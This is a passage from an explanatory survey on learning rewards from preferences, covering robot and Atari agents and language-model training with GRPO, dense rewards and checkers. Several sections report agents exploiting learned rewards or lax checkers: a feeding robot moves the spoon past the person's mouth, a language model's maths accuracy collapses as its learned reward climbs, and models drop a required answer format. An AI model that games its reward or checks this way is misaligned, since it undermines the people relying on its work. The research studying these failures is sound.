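Noise can also enter through the reward model's observations. A household robot learning to tidy up, for instance, might record the room temperature and the sound of children playing. Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity* by adding random numbers to a robot's observations. They used only correct labels and state that wrong labels are outside the scope of their work.

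R2N (Robust-to-Noise) begins by removing 80% of the connections between the reward model's inputs and its first layer. After every 100 updates, it drops the weakest fifth of the remaining connections and adds the same number where, judging by the gradient, they would reduce the loss most. Relevant inputs end up with more connections than random inputs do. R2N changes the agent's networks in a similar way.

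On a simulated running task where 90% of the inputs were random, R2N raised PEBBLE's final return, averaged over 14 runs, from 238 to 405, and RUNE's from 202 to 411. In a smaller experiment with five runs per setting, R2N scored 373 with 100 labels, while PEBBLE scored 277 even with 10,000. Without the added random inputs, PEBBLE did slightly better than R2N, at 765 compared with 710.

Only part of this benefit comes from a better reward model. In the same running task, the averages over five runs were 238 with no changes to the networks, 265 with changes only to the reward model, 327 with changes only to the agent's networks, and 385 with changes to both. An agent has to ignore irrelevant inputs when choosing actions as well as when predicting rewards.

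Independent random numbers are also a fairly mild test, because they have no lasting connection with the labels. When the extra inputs instead had distributions resembling those of real inputs, R2N's return on the running task fell to 220 even with 4,000 labels, still above PEBBLE's 94. An irrelevant input that correlates with good behaviour in the training clips is harder to rule out.

### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

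Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, show how serious such correlations can be. They fitted reward models to 52,326 correct comparisons for each of three simulated tasks, then trained agents on the learned rewards.

| Task | Correct predictions on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
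|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the training clips showed the spoon approaching the mouth from the front. The reward model learned that a smaller forward distance was better, but not that the distance should stop at zero, so it rewarded moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In the reaching task, fast movement was slightly more common in good clips. The agent learned to fold its arm and spin at speeds that did not appear in the reward model's training data.

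The new pairs used to measure accuracy came from the same kind of behaviour as the training pairs, so these errors appeared only when the agent moved away from that behaviour in search of more reward.

Wrong labels made the problem worse. Tien and colleagues tested judges who chose somewhat randomly, gave too little weight to the start of a clip, skipped pairs in which both clips were poor, or gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. The reward model's accuracy on new pairs stayed high, and in two cases was at least as high as with a perfect judge, but the agents did much worse. High accuracy at predicting preferences therefore doesn't show that wrong labels were harmless.

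### When a second agent cannot learn from the same reward

An agent can learn well alongside a reward model even if the finished model cannot train another agent. The frozen reward models in the 2018 Atari experiments had this problem. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) calls it a *relearning failure* and studies its causes in simpler tasks.

One experiment trained an agent to control a simulated running robot while collecting 2,000 synthetic labels in 50 rounds, and varied how long the agent trained between rounds. Each reward model was then frozen and used to train five new agents from scratch. As the total training of the original agent rose from 1 million to 8 million steps, that agent did better, but the new agents did worse.

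This is probably because an agent that trains for longer between rounds becomes good after only a few of them. With 8 million steps, it trains for 160,000 steps between batches of 40 labels, so most of the later clips show fast running and few show the stages between falling over and running. The reward model can then distinguish good running from slightly better running, but it gives poor guidance to an untrained agent. The first agent didn't need that guidance by the end, because it had learned those stages from earlier versions of the model. McKinney and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and they didn't find the same effect in a small grid task.

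Another grid task showed a different cause. A wall with a narrow gap divided the grid into an inner and an outer half, and the agent earned reward for staying inside. The first agent spent most of its time there, so the labels provided little information about the outer half. A single reward network sometimes gave very high rewards to places in the outer half, and some new agents went to those places and earned almost no true reward. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the first agent. The networks made different errors in places without labels, so averaging reduced the highest false rewards.

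The first agent performed about equally well with one network or five, so the problem didn't show up in its score. To find out whether a learned reward describes the task, we have to train a new agent on it. A failure matters much more if we hope to reuse the reward with a better learning algorithm or in a slightly different environment than if we only need the first agent and can discard the reward model.

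### What learned rewards look at

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) examined the reward model itself by blurring different parts of an Atari screen and measuring how much the predicted reward changed. In Seaquest, the most important area was usually the displayed score. The network could predict a reward from a change in the digits, without using any information about submarines or divers. In Breakout, the network relied mainly on the ball, because the displayed score changes one step too late to help.

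These networks learned to predict the true reward directly from expert play, not from preferences. They show that an Atari reward model can read the score, but not that the models in the preference experiments did. Christiano and colleagues and Ibarz and colleagues had both removed the score from the screen.

When Michaud and colleagues removed the displayed score after training, the Seaquest reward model's predictions became much noisier. An agent trained on them scored 540, compared with 712 when the score was visible. But the score of an agent trained on the true reward also fell, from 1,746 to 934, so the drop can't all be due to the reward model no longer being able to use the displayed score.

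A reward network that learns the wrong rule can still train an agent to do the task. In a small grid task, the agent received a reward of 1 for covering a goal block, but the network learned to predict 1 whenever no goal was visible. The two rules are usually equivalent because the agent hides the goal by standing on it. With two goals on the grid, the predictions were numerically wrong but still higher when the agent covered one of the goals, and a new agent learned to reach them. Michaud and colleagues point out that the learned rule could fail if the grid contained an object that deleted every goal, because the reward would lead the agent to that object.

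## Do learned preference rewards help language models explore?

In the NetHack experiments, a language model judged what a game-playing agent did, but a language model can also be the agent. Its state is then the question plus the text it has written so far, each action adds a *token* (a word or part of a word), and an episode is one complete answer.

For many maths and programming problems, a program can check the answer and give a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. An answer can be thousands of tokens long and receives only this one score, so the reward is sparse and delayed. A reward model trained on comparisons can grade the answers that fail, which might help the language model learn before it has solved a problem.

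### When every answer gets the same score

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a widely used method for training on such rewards. As Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, describe it, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and the advantage of answer i is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\mathrm{std}(R) + \epsilon},$$

where R̄ is the group's average reward, std(R) is its standard deviation, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so a solution that goes wrong only in its last step is penalised from the first word.

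If all the answers pass or all of them fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. With a success rate of p and G answers, this happens with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

The table shows how quickly the signal disappears. The last column gives the average number of answers the model must write to get at least one success and one failure, using a formula from *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025).

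| Success rate | No signal from 8 answers | No signal from 16 answers | Answers needed for a mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 100 |
| 10% | 43.0% | 18.5% | 10 |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | 3 |

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that 18.34% of groups of eight answers contained no success. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared training checkpoints and found that the share of problems with no correct answer correlated with performance at −0.86. Weaker models fail on more problems anyway, so this correlation doesn't show that missing signals made them weaker.

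Other evidence suggests that missing signals are only part of the difficulty. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) tracked 156 problems on which a model improved slowly. All of them produced a mixed group at least once across five training runs, and 35 did so at least as often as the average problem that the model learned well.

*DAPO* (2025) discards groups of answers that are all correct or all wrong, and samples more problems until the batch contains only groups with both. This makes each update more useful, but it skips the problems that the model cannot yet solve. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that the extra sampling took a lot of computation and hindered further improvement once accuracy had peaked, at around step 75.

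### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

A reward model rarely gives two answers the same score, so it nearly always produces some signal. But *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the signal can be too weak to use, even if the reward model ranks every answer correctly. The reward model also has to give clearly different scores to the answers that the language model is likely to write.

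They measure this with *reward variance*, the average squared difference between an answer's score and the average score, taken over the answers the model would write to a given question. The reason it matters is visible in the policy gradient, which is the average over answers y of

$$\left(r(y) - \bar r\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y).$$

Suppose the likely answers are ranked correctly but all score between 0.500 and 0.501. The first factor is then never larger than 0.001, so the update is tiny and the expected reward is almost flat around the starting model. An excellent answer with a score of 1 makes little difference if the model almost never writes it.

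The first theorem gives a minimum time for the average reward to rise by a fixed amount. This minimum grows with the inverse cube root of the starting reward variance, so it is ten times longer if the variance is a thousand times smaller. The minimum applies to the true reward as well as the learned one. Razin and colleagues also show that the slope changes slowly when the variance is low, so the model cannot quickly reach a region where the slope is steeper.

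Their second theorem is that, for any starting model, some perfectly accurate reward model makes learning arbitrarily slow, while some almost completely inaccurate one makes it fast. The inaccurate one can put nearly all the answers in the wrong order, as long as it scores one good answer far above the rest. Training then makes that answer more probable. This takes time at most proportional to one divided by the answer's starting probability, so the guarantee is of little use if the model would initially write the answer only once in a billion attempts.

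A third theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the language model it trains, because a score that separates one model's likely answers may barely separate another's. The second and third theorems assume that every possible answer has its own adjustable number, which isn't true of a real network.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters using several reward models. A strong existing reward model served as the true reward and labelled the comparisons instead of people. Some of the other reward models learned from comparisons of the language model's own answers, and others from comparisons of answers in an existing dataset. The team also made a version of the true reward that kept every ranking but compressed the differences between scores. They put all the rewards on a common scale before measuring their variance.

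| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Learned only from the model's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Learned from a half-and-half mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Learned only from the existing dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with compressed differences | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, a learned reward even worked better than training on the true reward. Across the six rewards other than the unmodified true reward, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers. Variance and accuracy together predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. Six reward models are too few to make these numbers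 precise, but similar patterns appeared with a smaller language model and a different true reward.

The early advantage didn't last. With longer training on a learned reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

The theory also helps explain why a model learns slowly from a pass-or-fail score on a hard problem. The score's variance is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so it is 0.25 when p is 50% and only 0.0099 when p is 1%. Even if the checker is perfectly accurate, nearly all answers to a hard problem get the same score. A learned reward can increase the variance by giving failed answers different scores. This is useful only if the higher-scoring failures are closer to a solution, since random scores would also increase the variance.

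GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which would turn scores between 0.500 and 0.501 into the same advantages as scores between 0 and 1. But the division would enlarge errors in those scores just as much, and it doesn't help when scores are exactly tied. Razin and colleagues report that the implications of their theory also held with GRPO.

### Spreading one score over many tokens

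A preference reward model usually scores only complete answers, so its reward also arrives at the end. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compare this difficulty to that of Montezuma's Revenge. They divide the final score among the tokens using the reward model's *attention weights*, which determine how much each token contributes to an internal calculation. A token with 20% of the attention gets 20% of the score. If these shares replace the final reward, each answer's shares still add up to its original score, so with no discounting the best policy stays the same.

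Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, instead run the reward model on the answer as it grows. A token's reward is the change in score when that token arrives:

$$\tilde r_t = r(x, y_{\le t}) - r(x, y_{\le t-1}),$$

where x is the question and y<sub>≤t</sub> is the answer up to token t. For example, if the score is 0.1 for the question alone, 0.6 after "Yes" and 0.8 at the end, the first word earns 0.5 and the rest of the answer earns 0.2. This is potential-based shaping with the partial score as the potential. The total differs from the original score only by the score of the question, which is the same for every answer.

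RED outperformed PPO in a question-answering test with three language models, according to both the reward model's scores and GPT-4's evaluations. The attention method did worse than ordinary PPO in the same test, although Chan and colleagues had reported that it made training faster and more stable. Attention may be a poor measure of how much a token contributed to the score.

Later methods divide the reward in different ways. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) divides it among sentences and then among the tokens in each sentence. According to *ARCA* (2026), another approach takes each token's reward from a model trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model's probabilities to fit preferences without a separate reward model.

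All of this concerns credit assignment. Dividing a score more carefully among the parts of an answer can show which part earned it, but the model has to write that answer first. Even the best policy under a learned reward may be poor if that reward doesn't match people's preferences.

The drawbacks of denser rewards can also outweigh their benefits. Singh and colleagues tested rewards based on the checker. They cut each answer at five points, had the model continue four times from each point, and used the fraction of correct continuations to estimate how likely the partial answer was to lead to a correct one. The reward for each segment was the change in this estimate.

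After the same number of updates, a model with 1.5 billion parameters was 1.5 percentage points more accurate with the dense reward than with pass-or-fail GRPO. However, the continuations used 91% of all the tokens generated in training. With an equal number of tokens, GRPO made 584 updates and the dense reward only 50, and the model trained with the dense reward was 14.3 points less accurate than the one trained with GRPO. With equal training time, the gap was 7.8 points. Using one continuation instead of four reduced these gaps to 6.8 and 2.2 points.

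RED avoids most of this extra computation because it reuses a reward model that has to process the answer anyway. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against rewards learned from preferences, but it is a good reason to distrust comparisons that count only updates. It also suggests a more efficient use of the computing budget. With equal numbers of tokens, choosing problems the model was predicted to solve about half the time raised accuracy by 0.8 points on the same model and 1.7 points on a smaller one.

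### Grading answers within the limits of a checker

The clearest gains come from using a learned reward and a checker together. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, introduce HERO, which lets the reward model rank answers only within the groups that the checker creates:

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha\,u & \text{if the answer fails,}\\ (1-\beta) + 2\beta\,u & \text{if it passes.}\end{cases}$$

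Here u is the answer's learned score, rescaled within its group so that the lowest score is 0 and the highest is 1. With α = β = 0.05, failed answers receive between −0.05 and 0.05, and passing answers receive between 0.95 and 1.05. A failed answer therefore always receives less than a passing one, whatever its learned score. If all the answers fail, they still receive different rewards.

HERO also multiplies all the rewards for a problem by a factor that is larger when the learned scores vary more. The table shows results for a model with 4 billion parameters. Each cell gives average accuracy on four tests with answers that are easy to check, then average accuracy on two tests with answers that are hard to check.

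| Training problems | Reward model alone | Checker alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Mixed | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

With a weaker starting model of 8 billion parameters, HERO again had the best averages, although its lead on the easily checked tests was only 2.0 points after training on easily checked problems. Simply adding the two rewards, with three different weightings, gave scores between 55.9 and 58.7 on those tests, compared with 62.0 for HERO. *GDEPO* (2026) points out that adding rewards can give a correct answer a negative advantage. For example, a correct answer that earns 1 for correctness and 0.1 on each of two style scores totals 1.2, while a wrong answer that earns 0.9 on each style score totals 1.8.

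Grading the wrong answers seems to have mattered most. When Tao and colleagues graded the wrong answers but gave all correct ones the same reward, accuracy on easily checked tests rose from 59.4 to 61.4. This fits the idea that a learned reward helps when the checker can't distinguish between answers.

It is less clear that HERO helped the model explore. Each easily checked training problem already had a generated solution that passed the checker, unlike a game in which nobody has found the first reward. On the hard-to-check problems, some of the benefit could come from correcting the checker's mistakes. In a separate test on such problems, one rule-based checker accepted only 68.4% of correct answers and another accepted 38.6%. The reward model accepted 91.7% of correct answers at a low threshold, but it also accepted 46.4% of wrong answers.

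The reward model in these experiments learned from answers that a program had checked, not from people's preferences. Like SORS, which ranked a robot's attempts by their sparse reward, it generalised from known successes and failures. HERO therefore shows that a learned reward can add information to a checker's results, but not that this information came from human judgement.

### What happens under longer training

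The main argument for keeping a sparse reward is that a model will eventually exploit a learned one. Tao and colleagues saw this when they trained on hard-to-check problems with the reward model as the only source of reward. In the first 100 steps, the average learned reward rose from below 5 to over 30. Accuracy on a standard set of maths problems was about 75% at step 50, below 20% at step 100, and near zero at step 150. Atari agents trained on frozen reward models collapsed in a similar way. On easy-to-check problems, the same reward model gave steady progress, and accuracy settled at about 80%.

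One reply to this objection is to limit the learned reward to a narrow band. In HERO, if the group contains correct answers, a wrong answer gains only a little by scoring highly with the reward model and still receives a lower reward than every correct one. The protection is weaker when every answer fails, because which failures are reinforced then depends only on the reward model. If the trainer uses GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, the narrow band doesn't keep those updates small. *VeriGate* (2026) also uses a checker, to control when learned scores for individual steps affect training.

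Another reply is to stop training early. Razin and colleagues note that people commonly train on a learned reward for only a few passes, the period in which an inaccurate reward with high variance can do better than an accurate one. However, stopping early requires an independent measure of quality to detect when the true reward has started to fall.

Checkers have loopholes too. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, one checker accepted a correct final number even if the model hadn't put it in the required box, and models gradually stopped using the box. A stricter checker fixed this without reducing accuracy. The fault was easier to find and repair than a mistake spread across a reward model's weights would be. However, there may be no checker for tasks such as writing a helpful reply.

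### Bonuses for unlikely answers

Preference training can also encourage exploration directly. In online preference training, a judge labels new pairs of answers as the model learns. Training usually includes a *KL penalty*, which discourages the model from moving far from a reference model, normally its starting version. The model produces different answers only through random sampling, so a good answer that it rarely writes may never reach the judge.

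One family of methods tries to fix this through optimism, which means assuming that unfamiliar answers might be good until labels show otherwise. These methods train the reward model both to fit the labels and to make the highest achievable reward, after the KL penalty, as large as possible. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) proves that, under the usual KL penalty, this extra goal leads to the same policies as training without it. Intuitively, the reward model can increase the achievable reward by adding the same amount to every answer's score, which changes no comparison and no policy. With several other penalties, the extra goal favours answers that the reference model already writes often.

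The replacement, the general exploratory bonus, depends on the probability the model gives to each answer. In one simple version, it lowers the probability of rejected answers that the reference model tends to write, which leaves more probability for answers the reference model seldom writes. It applies only to rejected answers so that it doesn't make preferred ones less likely. Some earlier methods are special cases of this bonus once their practical approximations are included, which may explain why they worked despite the flaw in the original theory.

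On general instructions, the gains were small. With one model and the usual KL penalty, answers beat those of the base model 73.1% of the time after ordinary DPO and 74.3% to 75.0% of the time after training with the three versions of the bonus. For another model, the win rate rose from 78.4% with ordinary DPO to between 79.7% and 81.0% with the bonus. Measures of wording diversity hardly changed. A reward model supplied the preference labels.

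The bonus helped more on hard maths problems. Li and colleagues removed the problems that a 7-billion-parameter model could solve within two attempts and trained on the remaining 12,000. The table shows how often at least one of 16 attempts at a problem was correct on three tests.

| Test | DPO | DPO with an exploratory bonus |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 89.8% | 92.8% to 93.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 57.8% | 64.6% to 65.8% |
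| AIME 2025 | 23.2% | 28.2% to 29.5% |

This is better evidence of exploration than a higher average score, because it measures whether the model can find a correct answer at all. But the gain came from the bonus, and people's preferences played no part in it because a checker made the labels in this experiment. Each training pair contained one correct answer and one wrong one, so a problem contributed nothing until the model had answered it correctly.

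### Where the comparison with Atari breaks down

An agent that picked tokens at random would almost never write a correct proof. A pretrained language model has already learned a lot from human text, so it is more like the Atari agents that had studied an expert's recordings. Before any reinforcement learning, it may solve a problem once in a hundred attempts, whereas random play in Montezuma's Revenge almost never earns a reward. Its failed attempts also often contain useful steps for a judge to compare.

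The same knowledge limits exploration. The model mostly samples answers to which it already assigns high probability, and the KL penalty keeps its policy close to the initial one. An Atari agent has no such penalty, so its policy can move far from where it started.

Returning to an earlier point is also trivial for a language model. Go-Explore had to restore a saved game, but a partial answer is just text, so the model can continue from it repeatedly. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) shows the model the beginning of a known solution and adjusts how much it reveals to reach a target success rate, much like starting an Atari agent near the end of a recorded game. This made many previously hopeless problems learnable, but the method needs a reference solution for each one.

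Some problems remain as hard to explore as Montezuma's Revenge. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected maths problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model always solved or always failed in 512 attempts, and found that the checker's reward gave the model no useful signal on them. On a problem the model always failed, a reward model could still rank the 512 attempts. Whether following that ranking would lead to a solution depends on how well the reward model can recognise progress on a problem the language model has never solved.
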